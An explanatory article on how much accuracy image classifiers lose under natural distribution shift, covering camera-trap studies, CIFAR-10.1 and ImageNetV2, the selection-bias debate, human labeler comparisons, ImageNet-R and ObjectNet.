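# How much accuracy neural networks lose under natural distribution shift

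## What natural distribution shift is and how accuracy loss is counted

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Neural networks usually make more mistakes after such a shift, sometimes on data that people find no harder. The loss matters in practice because a model's reported accuracy is normally measured on data much like its training data.

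Ecologists watch animals with camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when heat or motion triggers them. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a neural network on images from ten of the cameras to identify the animal in each picture as one of 15 classes, such as coyote or bird. The network got 19.06% wrong on images that the same ten cameras took on other days, and 41.04% wrong on images from nine cameras absent from the training data.

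Both tests covered the same region and the same classes, in similar proportions, so Beery and colleagues thought that class frequencies probably did not explain the loss. But the new cameras had different backgrounds. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a paper on classifiers for British wildlife, points out that a fixed camera always photographs the same scene and models learn to exploit it, so a test at familiar cameras overstates accuracy at new ones. According to *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), headline accuracy figures still routinely drop when a model is first used in a new place.

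### Test sets and the gap

A distribution, in this setting, is whatever process produces the inputs and their correct labels: these cameras, at these sites, in these months. Developers collect examples from that process, train on most of them and hold back the rest as a test set. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out data from the distribution on which the model trained. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct answers on data from a different distribution with the same task and compatible labels. If D is the first distribution, D′ the second and f the model, then

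gap = acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f),

in percentage points. The camera-trap network had an ID accuracy of 80.9% and an OOD accuracy of 59.0%, a gap of 22.0 points.

A small error on a held-out test set gives a statistical guarantee of in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is accuracy on new samples from exactly the same distribution (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021, *Accuracy on the Line*). The guarantee doesn't cover images from a camera that wasn't used to collect the original data.

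A model may score lower on new data because the data are harder, so not every gap is due to the shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of shifts from applied work, gives the example of finding wheat heads in photographs of fields. The heads are harder to tell apart in regions where wheat grows more densely, and a model would score lower there even if all its training photographs came from those regions. To check for this, Koh and colleagues prefer to mix examples from the new distribution into the training set and score the resulting model on the same new test data. If that model does well, the shift explains the loss. The check needs many labeled examples from the new source, which are often unavailable, so researchers commonly compare one model's scores on two test sets instead.

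Wrong labels and missing classes can also distort the comparison between the original and new test sets. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) therefore used natural test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed. When a new test set covered only some of the original classes, they computed the original accuracy on those classes alone.

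### Kinds of shift

Taori and colleagues count a shift as natural if the new data consist of unmodified images, and as synthetic if researchers altered existing images to test robustness. The best-known synthetic test for image classifiers is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet images at five levels of severity each. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and exactly defined, but across 204 image classifiers, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shift at most weakly predicted robustness to natural shift.

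Natural shifts differ among themselves in what changes. Koh and colleagues treat data as a mixture of domains, where a domain is a source such as one camera, one hospital or one region. The training distribution is then

P_train = Σ_d q_d P_d,

where P_d is the distribution of domain d and q_d is its share of the mixture. In the camera-trap test the domains were new: the nine unfamiliar cameras had a share of zero in training. In other cases every test domain appears in the training data and only the shares change. A classifier of satellite images may train on many pictures of the Americas and few of Africa, and then have to serve both.

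The passage of time can cause either kind of change, or both. For their satellite task, Koh and colleagues trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onward, after new construction had altered the land. Images from a fixed camera also change with the seasons. Beery and colleagues split their training and test images by alternating days because a single cut-off date made the task harder, as the vegetation and mix of species changed over time.

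### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot use

Nearly all image classifiers are now pretrained, which means they are trained on a large general dataset before being applied to a particular task. Fine-tuning is further training on data from that task. The 2018 camera-trap network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of web photographs, and then fine-tuned on camera-trap images.

In zero-shot use, a model is applied to a task without training on that task's dataset. The user supplies the name of each class. A model pretrained on images and text together turns each name into a vector w_c and the image x into a vector f(x), then predicts the class with the largest product w_c · f(x). For such a model, "in-distribution" refers by convention to the benchmark on which the competing models trained, although it did not train on that benchmark itself.

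Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, applied this procedure at 546 camera traps with BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on biological images and text. They gave it the list of species to expect at each site. Accuracy, averaged over species, exceeded 90% at 161 cameras and was between 50% and 80% at another 162. On 20 cameras for which they list results, plain fine-tuning on all earlier images from a camera lowered average accuracy on the following period to 53.2%, from 75.8% for the same model used zero-shot, without fine-tuning. They attribute the drop partly to change over time and partly to the data, since a camera may record very few images of some species in any one period. A more careful fine-tuning recipe raised the average to 82.2%.

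### Spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but disappears or reverses in the new data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses cows as its example. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Standard training, formally called empirical risk minimization (ERM), doesn't prevent this because it minimizes the average loss, a measure of error, over the training examples. Using a background that matches the correct label lowers that average as effectively as using the animal itself.

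Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset to expose the effect in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of waterbirds mostly onto water backgrounds and photographs of landbirds mostly onto land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The images are composites, so the shift is synthetic, and the size of this gap is little evidence of how much accuracy networks lose under natural shifts. The paper reports a similar pattern on unaltered photographs of celebrities, where hair color was the label and gender the misleading feature. Accuracy there was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

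### Two benchmarks and three metrics

Much of the evidence on natural shift starts from two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The version of ImageNet that researchers have used since 2012 has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, which usually serve as the test set. The classes are fine-grained and include 120 dog breeds. ImageNet's makers gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and other search engines, then paid online workers to confirm that each showed the intended object (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Its images come from a larger web collection, 80 Million Tiny Images.

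The usual score on both is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the model's first choice is the correct class. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient and counts the images for which the correct class is among the model's first five choices (*Ristretto*, 2016).

Accuracy is a poor guide when some classes are rare. If 95 of 100 pictures show deer and five show pangolins, a model that always answers "deer" is 95% accurate but finds no pangolins. Macro F1 corrects for this. For each class, it combines precision P (the share of the model's "pangolin" answers that are right) and recall R (the share of actual pangolins that the model finds) as 2PR/(P + R), then takes the unweighted average over classes. The deer-only model scores about 0.97 on deer and 0 on pangolins, so its macro F1 is 0.49. Koh and colleagues score camera-trap models this way because ecologists most need to count rare and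 endangered species.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. A satellite-image model that Koh and colleagues tested was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa, so its worst-group accuracy was 32.8%. A model can show a large loss by this metric even when its average accuracy barely changes.

### Three ways to count a loss

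Taori and colleagues give an example of two classifiers. The first scores 80% on the original test set and 75% on the new data, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the new data, but it loses 14 points under the shift, while the first loses five. A user who cares only about results on the new data should choose the second, though a researcher looking for a training method that makes models less sensitive to shift may learn more from the first.

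Researchers can measure accuracy loss by subtracting accuracies or by dividing error rates, and which loss is worse can depend on the method. When Beery and colleagues repeated their experiment on images cropped to the animal, the accuracy gap in percentage points was roughly half that on full images, but the ratio of error rates was larger.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap in points | OOD error ÷ ID error |
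|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model of Taori and colleagues | 80% | 75% | 5 | 1.25 |
| Second model of Taori and colleagues | 90% | 76% | 14 | 2.40 |
| Camera traps, full images (Beery and colleagues) | 80.9% | 59.0% | 22.0 | 2.15 |
| Camera traps, cropped images (Beery and colleagues) | 91.9% | 80.4% | 11.4 | 2.40 |

Both counts are correct, but each can mislead when accuracy is high. The gap in percentage points shrinks as both accuracies approach 100%, so a good model can look robust merely because it makes few errors on either test set. The ratio of error rates can make a small loss look large, since a fall from 99% to 98% doubles the error rate.

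Whether image classifiers became more robust after AlexNet, a network from 2012, depends on how accuracy loss is counted. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet with its successors on corrupted images. ResNet-50, one of those successors, had on average about 77% of AlexNet's error rate on these images, which looks like progress. But the increase in error from clean to corrupted images was about 5% larger for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet, so ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images because it was more accurate in general.

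That finding suggests a third count, which compares a model's accuracy on the new data with the typical accuracy of other models that have the same ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues call the difference effective robustness. Suppose models with 80% ID accuracy typically reach 68% on the new data, and those with 90% typically reach 78%. The first of the two classifiers then does seven points better than expected, and the second does two points worse. This count requires scores for many other models, and choosing different ones can change its sign. If the typical figure at 90% were 74%, the second classifier would be two points better than expected, despite its 14-point gap.

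### The central question

Larger pretrained models tend to score higher on both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data. If their OOD accuracy is no higher than their ID accuracy predicts, pretraining helps only in the way that any other gain in accuracy would, and a developer can forecast the loss from older models. If it is higher, something about the pretraining data or method makes models less sensitive to shift. Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that pretrained models showed the same relationship between ID and OOD accuracy as other models on some datasets and departed from it on others.

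Work from 2026 has not settled the question. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) evaluated models pretrained for tabular data and found a gap under every pretraining strategy and every type of shift it tested, though the gap may still be smaller than expected. For tissue images, *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) found only weak correlations (0.15 to 0.55) between a model's number of weights and its robustness, and it attributes robustness more to diverse pretraining data than to size. Those correlations come from deliberately perturbed images, so they are weak evidence about natural shift.

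A high score on new data is not enough to calculate how much accuracy a model has lost. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) tested a camera-trap system for African wildlife that combines a general animal detector with a classifier built on DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network. The system named the species correctly in 90.1% of 27,678 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, taken from datasets not used in its training. Two simpler detectors trained on the same regional photographs scored 55.6% and 54.7%, largely because they failed to find any animal in about a quarter of the images. Fergus reports an ID macro F1 of 0.991 for the classifier, but the gap can't be calculated by subtracting one score from the other, because the F1 applies to animals already cropped from their pictures, whereas the 90.1% also depends on finding them.

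## Test sets rebuilt by the original recipe: CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2

Images from a new camera have new backgrounds, so some loss of accuracy on them is unsurprising. A stricter test keeps the source and the procedure the same and changes only the images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) attempted this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building second test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, now called CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. Researchers had compared models, and often tuned them, on the original test sets for about ten years, so the published scores might have reflected those particular images more than a general ability to recognize objects. Every model that Recht and colleagues tried scored lower on the new sets.

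### Repeating the recipe

80 Million Tiny Images, which is organized by search keyword, contains many suitable images that CIFAR-10 did not use. It also contains an exact copy of every CIFAR-10 image, which let Recht and colleagues look up each image's keyword. They kept the 25 most common keywords for each class, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. The mix of keywords matters because images in the same class can look very different. For example, the most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber", and a stealth bomber looks little like an airliner.

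One author then did the job of CIFAR-10's student labelers, following the original written instructions to pick about 9,000 candidate images. A second author removed unclear or unsuitable images. From the rest, the team sampled about 2,000 images in the same keyword proportions as CIFAR-10 and discarded near-duplicates.

For ImageNet they imitated the validation set, because most papers report scores on it and nearly all its images came from a single source, Flickr. The work had four steps:

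1. **Search.** They searched Flickr for each class name and its synonyms. The time window ran from July 11, 2012 to July 11, 2013, directly after the final release of the 2012 dataset, because ImageNet might already have used up the best pictures from its own period. For classes with too few good images, they extended the window by a year and tried other search terms. They sorted results by upload date, since Flickr's "relevance" ranking might depend on a model trained on ImageNet. The searches returned 208,145 candidates.
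2. **Annotation.** Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a class definition and a grid of 48 images, and selected the images that showed the class. At least ten workers judged each image. The share who selected it is its selection frequency. Each grid included at least six original validation images, so the same workers rated old and new pictures.
3. **Sampling.** For each class, the team sorted the original images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range.
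4. **Review.** The authors checked every image and replaced those with wrong labels or near-duplicates, over 33 rounds. In one round, about half the great white sharks were statues or museum models, which are rarer in the original set, so the authors swapped some for live sharks.

The finished set has 10,000 images. The team did not measure any model's accuracy on either new set until that set was final. They later tested models on earlier versions of the ImageNet set and found that the review had raised accuracy by about four points, so it did not cause the losses.

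### Three possible sources of the loss

Let S be the original test set, drawn from distribution D, and S′ the new one, drawn from D′. Recht and colleagues split the difference in error rates into three parts. In terms of accuracy, the split is

acc_S − acc_S′ = (acc_S − acc_D) + (acc_D − acc_D′) + (acc_D′ − acc_S′).

The first part, the adaptivity gap, is how far the old test score overstates accuracy on D because researchers chose models and settings by their results on S. The second, the distribution gap, comes from any systematic difference between the old and new images. The third, the generalization gap, comes from chance in drawing the new sample.

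Nobody had tuned a model on the new images, so the third part is only sampling error. An accuracy p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 10,000 images, the standard error is at most half a point, so the 95% confidence interval is at most about ±1 point and the 99.99% interval at most ±2 points. For a model near 90% accuracy on the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1, the 95% interval is about ±1.4 points. Most of the measured losses are several times larger than these margins.

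The other two parts are harder to separate. New images from D itself would separate them, but Recht and colleagues knew of none held back from the original collection of either dataset, so they compared many models instead.

### The size of the drops

The team tested 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet, including a few methods older than modern neural networks. The CIFAR-10 models lost 3 to 15 points of accuracy. On ImageNet, the neural networks lost 10.3 to 13.6 points of top-1 accuracy, which the paper summarizes as 11 to 14.

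| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Gap in points | New error ÷ original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (not a deep network) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 1.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 2.28 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.81 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.29 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 63.3% | 12.8 | 1.54 |
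| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.63 |

PNASNet, the best ImageNet model in the test, also fell from 96% to 90% in top-5 accuracy. The winners of ImageNet's yearly competition reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the drop equals roughly five years of progress.

The losses follow a regular pattern. Plotted against each other, the two accuracies fall close to a straight line on both benchmarks:

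- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. By the first formula, a CIFAR-10 model at 90% should score 79.4% on the new images and a model at 95% should score 87.9%, so five points gained on the old test bring about eight and a half on the new one. (Over a wide range of accuracies, a line on the probit scale fits the ImageNet results better.)

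### Why overfitting to the old test set is an unlikely cause

For both pairs of test sets, the line fitted to new accuracy against old has a slope above 1, and the models' ranking barely changes. AlexNet is 64th of 67 on both ImageNet sets, and PNASNet goes from first to third, within a tenth of a point of the new leader. These results are evidence against the idea that years of tuning fitted models to the quirks of the old test images. If it had, later models should have the most inflated scores, because they are the product of more tuning. Part of each gain on the old set would then vanish on the new one, and the slope would be below 1. In the extreme case, accuracy on new images would stop rising. Models that owed their rank to lucky tuning would also fall behind others.

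The slope of 1.69 is weaker evidence that better models are more robust, because gaps in percentage points shrink anyway as accuracy nears 100%, and the error ratios in the table rise with accuracy on both benchmarks. The case against overfitting doesn't depend on better models being more robust, only on gains on the old images carrying over in full to the new ones.

The argument does not rule out overfitting that inflates every model's score by about the same amount, because that would shift the line down without tilting it. Recht and colleagues concede this possibility, but their cross-validation experiments make it less likely. They retrained three CIFAR-10 models five times each, holding out a different fifth of the original training images for testing and adding the old test images to the training data. A VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out images, against 93.6%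 on the usual test set and 84.9% on CIFAR-10.1. In a similar experiment on ImageNet, ResNet-50 had a top-5 accuracy of about 92.6% on each held-out portion, compared with 84.7% on the new test set. Researchers had not used those portions as test sets, so scores inflated by tuning to the test set should have dropped on them. The check is imperfect because researchers also tune models to fit the training images well.

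It is unclear why so much test-set reuse did so little harm. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may learn little from a test set if they act only on clear improvements, or that the networks people actually train may be too similar to overfit to its quirks.

### Looking for the shift in CIFAR-10.1

The distribution gap is the main candidate for explaining the accuracy drop, since sampling error is excluded and overfitting is unlikely. Yet Recht and colleagues had trouble finding a difference between the old and new CIFAR-10 images. The original test set contains about 800 near-duplicates of training images, which models classify almost perfectly, but removing them would lower a typical score by only 0.6 points. Retuning a VGG network's settings for the new images raised its accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%. A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right at most 53.1%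 of the time, which is compatible with guessing.

They also added half of CIFAR-10.1 to the training data and tested on the other half. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. The first report, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), presents this as further evidence that there was no large shift. The 2019 paper gives a second possible explanation, that the model could not learn the new distribution. The test was weak because the added images made up only about 2% of the training data.

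A later paper, *AutoSciDACT* (2025), did detect a difference. Its method uses a trained network to reduce each image to four numbers, then compares whole collections statistically. With 8,500 images from the original test set and 1,500 from CIFAR-10.1, it found a clear shift. The two findings are compatible, because a difference too faint to identify the origin of a single image can still show up across 1,500 of them. However, detecting a shift this way doesn't reveal which property of the images lowers accuracy.

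Recht and colleagues suspected that the human filtering step caused the shift. Two of them had replaced the original student labelers, and people differ in which pictures they accept as clear examples. A second rebuild, CIFAR-10.2, also drew on Tiny Images but used different annotators, and Miller and colleagues likewise classify it as a shift caused by human filtering.

### The rule for selecting images

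The team tested this suspicion directly on ImageNet. They assembled three test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, using a different selection rule for each, and checked the labels in all of them. MatchedFrequency follows the selection frequencies of the original images and is the set people usually mean by ImageNetV2. Threshold0.7 takes images that at least 70% of workers selected. TopImages takes the ten most-selected images in each class.

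| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy | Average change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

When the test set contains only the easiest candidates, models slightly exceed their original accuracy. The choice of selection rule changes top-1 accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and strongest networks tested, excluding AlexNet and similarly weak models. All three sets contain correctly labeled photographs from the same website. Recht and colleagues calculate that they could have built an even harder set from images that, on average, more than half the workers selected.

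A reported loss on "new ImageNet images" therefore depends partly on how the images were filtered. Workers selected the original validation images 71% of the time on average, slightly less often than those in MatchedFrequency. If selection frequency measures how easy an image is, MatchedFrequency should have been no harder than the original set, so the accuracy loss on it is puzzling.

### The selection-bias objection

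Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) gave a statistical explanation for the puzzle in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it, but its recorded score, based on ten votes, is only a rough estimate. Unclear images are more common among the Flickr candidates than in ImageNet, which had already been filtered. A high-scoring candidate is therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to be a mediocre image that got lucky votes. As a result, matching the recorded scores of old and new images leaves the new ones with lower true frequencies.

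The same effect occurs with coin flips. If you flip 1,024 fair coins ten times each, about one will land heads every time. Its record will be the same as a two-headed coin's, but it will land heads on only about half of its future flips.

Engstrom and colleagues work out the bias in a simplified model. True selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the Flickr candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. (A beta distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1, and Beta(α, β) has the mean α/(α + β).) If n workers judge each image, the rebuilt set has the distribution

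n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr.

If α = β = 2, the average true frequency is 0.50 among the candidates and 0.60 in ImageNet. With ten workers per image, the first weight is 10/14, or 71%, and the second is 29%. The rebuilt set behaves as if 29% of it came from the unfiltered pool, so its average true frequency is 0.71 × 0.60 + 0.29 × 0.50 = 0.57. The votes used for selection still average 0.60, so the original records don't show the shortfall. Forty workers per image would raise the true average to 0.59, but the bias disappears only as the number of workers approaches infinity.

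To measure the real shortfall, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image. Workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7% of the time. Recht and colleagues had recorded the opposite order, with 71% for the original images and 73% for ImageNetV2. Both new figures are higher, probably because the new study screened its workers more strictly.

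The original votes support the same conclusion. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts for noisier estimates. They also used some of the votes to select images and the rest to check them, and found that the votes used for selection overstated the true frequency by two to three points.

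Next, they estimated what models would score on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched those of the original. Weighting the images by the 40 new votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remained because 40 votes are still a noisy measure. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates the bias by leaving out one vote at a time, lowered the drop to 4.6 points. Fitting a smooth curve to the unseen true frequencies lowered it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points, about 30% of the original drop.

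The correction also lowers the slope of the fitted line from 1.13 ± 0.05 in their data to 1.01 ± 0.09. A slope of about 1 still shows no sign of the diminishing returns that overfitting would produce, but it is no longer evidence that better models lose fewer points on ImageNet.

The 3.6-point estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curves, and the jackknife estimate is a point higher. Engstrom and colleagues did not model other biases that might reduce the remaining drop further, such as some workers being stricter than others. Another is that two groups of workers, the first annotators and the later ones, had approved the original images, but only the later group had approved the new ones. Whatever drop is left could come from distribution shift, overfitting to the old test set or both.

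Their correction concerns only the cause of the drop, and models still score about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2. It also doesn't apply directly to CIFAR-10.1, whose makers matched keywords and didn't use worker votes.

### Images with several correct labels

Scoring is another possible cause. ImageNet assigns one label to each picture, so a model that answers "laptop" for a photo of a laptop on a desk is marked wrong if the label is "desk". If the new set has a larger share of such pictures, top-1 accuracy will fall even when the answers are reasonable. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found two valid labels on 23.85% of ImageNetV2 images and more than two on another 24.03%. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the accuracy drop to ImageNetV2's higher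 share of images with multiple valid labels.

An earlier experiment limits how much this can explain. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) reviewed all 182,597 distinct predictions that 72 models had made on 40,683 images from both sources, and recorded which were acceptable. Multi-label accuracy counts an answer as correct if it matches any acceptable label. By this measure, all the models still lost 5 to 8 points on ImageNetV2. ResNet-50 lost 8.4 points on a sample of the images, compared with 12.8 in top-1 accuracy on the full sets. Ambiguous labels seem to account for roughly a third of its drop. That share may overlap with the selection bias, because a worker may pass over a picture in which the named object is one of several.

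### Five people on the same images

The replication's four authors also worked on this second paper. Its main experiment is relevant to the issue raised by Engstrom and colleagues, though the paper does not discuss their statistical argument. If the new images are simply harder, people should do worse on them too.

Five of the paper's authors learned to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They practiced on validation images outside the test sample and wrote a guide to classes that are hard to tell apart. Each then labeled 1,000 images from the original validation set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. They spent a median of 26 seconds per image.

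| Labeler or model | Original, multi-label accuracy | ImageNetV2, multi-label accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |

No person's accuracy changed by more than a percentage point. Humans A, B and C had helped review the labels and might have remembered some images, although they stayed away from the data for six months. Humans D and E had never seen the test images, and their gaps were just as small. FixRes, the best model in the comparison, was pretrained on a billion Instagram images, roughly a thousand times the size of ImageNet's training set, yet its gap was no smaller than that of AdvProp, which had no such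 pretraining.

The contrast between humans and models was greatest on the 590 classes of inanimate objects, which don't require people to tell dog breeds apart. Human C scored 99.1% on the original images and 99.8% on the new ones, while the FixRes model fell from 95.0% to 89.1%.

A smaller test on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. Recht and colleagues showed nine graduate students the roughly 5% of images in each set that models most often got wrong. Four did better on the old images and five on the new ones, and on average the students scored 0.8 points higher on the new images.

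These results don't refute the selection-bias argument. Selection frequency measures how often crowd workers accept a given label while scanning a grid of 48 pictures. The five labelers had trained for weeks and could study each picture for as long as they liked. If an image has an odd angle or a small object, a hurried worker might reject it and a network might misclassify it, even though a trained person would label it correctly. With 1,000 images per set, the experiment could also miss a real difference of one or two percentage points in any one person's accuracy.

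The new images seem to have been slightly harder for people as well. The labelers' median time was a minute or less for 77% of the original images and 73% of the new ones. On these quickly labeled images alone, four of the five people scored above 98% on both sets, but FixRes still dropped from 96.2% to 92.3% and ResNet-50 from 86.8% to 79.6%.

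## ImageNet test sets with new viewpoints, styles and hard cases

ImageNetV2 used ImageNet's procedure for collecting pictures to build a new test set. In 2019 and 2020, other researchers deliberately departed from that procedure, building test sets with household objects in odd positions, drawings and toys, neighboring frames of a video, and pictures that a network had already misclassified. On most of these sets, networks lost far more than the 12 points of accuracy they typically lost on ImageNetV2. The dataset papers tested networks published between 2012 and 2020, so their figures are not a guide to current models.

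### Matching the classes before subtracting

Most of these sets cover only some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a network's accuracy depends heavily on which classes a test includes. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. They avoided classes that are hard to tell apart, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. ResNet-50 correctly classifies about 76% of all ImageNet validation images, 92.1% of those in the 200 chosen classes, and 36.1% of the renditions. Its accuracy therefore drops by 56 points when the classes are held fixed. Comparing the renditions with the full validation set gives a drop of only 40 points, because the full set includes harder classes.

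Comparing with overall ImageNet accuracy can also overstate the loss. It would do so for ObjectNet, the set of household objects, because the classes it shares with ImageNet are slightly harder than the average ImageNet class.

Some papers still compare accuracy on the full ImageNet with accuracy on a shifted set that covers fewer classes. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, scores 66.72% on the full ImageNet and 73.98% on ImageNet-R, which makes renditions look easier than photographs. They include that pair in their average drop of 9.52 points over four shifted sets. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) recomputes ID accuracy on the classes that each set covers. The networks in that study classify only 100 ImageNet classes, 19 of which occur in ImageNet-R.

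### ObjectNet: household objects in random positions

People who post photographs online tend to show an object from its usual side and in its usual place. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this bias by paying Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app assigned each worker one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and drew a labeled box on the screen to help them line up the object. Workers saw a short description but almost never an example, because an example might have led them to pick typical-looking objects.

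The team collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. Nearly a quarter of submissions were photographs of a screen, which the team removed because they are very easy for networks to classify. The finished set has 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet. It has no training images, and its license forbids training on the test images.

Six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet images of the same 113 classes. ResNet-152 correctly classified 29% of the ObjectNet images. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap stayed about the same.

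Barbu and colleagues attribute the loss to the random rooms, angles and rotations. For each class, they ranked the settings of each factor by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the results at each rank over all classes. The gap between best and worst was 15 points for rooms, 15 for angles and 20 for rotations. This method exaggerates the effects, because chance alone makes some settings score higher than others. The shared classes have about 164 photographs each, or 41 per room. If a network's true accuracy on a class were 30% in every room, its best room would still score about 15 points above its worst, on average. These factors may well matter, but the figures can't show how much of the loss each one causes.

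A second experiment tested whether training on some of the ObjectNet photographs would remove the difficulty. The team made a one-time exception to their rule against such training and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight photographs per class, to 45% with 16, and to 50% with 64. In earlier work on 11 other datasets, eight images per class had raised accuracy by an average of about 37 points. ObjectNet therefore seems hard to learn from a few examples, although retraining every layer might have helped more.

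People did much better than the networks in a preliminary test, where seven annotators were about 95% accurate when asked which objects were present in a photograph. The pictures they consistently got wrong showed unusual examples of a class or angles that hid an object's shape.

### The dispute over ObjectNet

Soon after ObjectNet appeared, Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected to how its makers had tested the networks. Most ImageNet pictures show a single object, often close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show several. A network can then be marked wrong for naming another object in the picture, as on ImageNetV2. The dataset's makers, however, describe their objects as mostly centered and rarely hidden.

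In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) drew a box around the labeled object in all 18,574 ObjectNet photographs of classes shared with ImageNet, then ran six networks on the boxed areas alone. Cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points when the same code processed both the crops and the full photographs. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Accuracy on the crops was only 10 to 15 points above the ObjectNet team's published figures for full photographs. Borji's own full-photograph scores were lower than theirs, possibly because the team had combined predictions over several altered copies of each picture.

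Borji estimates that even if cropping added 30 points to the published ObjectNet scores, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. This estimate compares cropped ObjectNet pictures with uncropped ImageNet pictures. Cropping gives the network information about the object's location, so a fully matched test would crop both sets.

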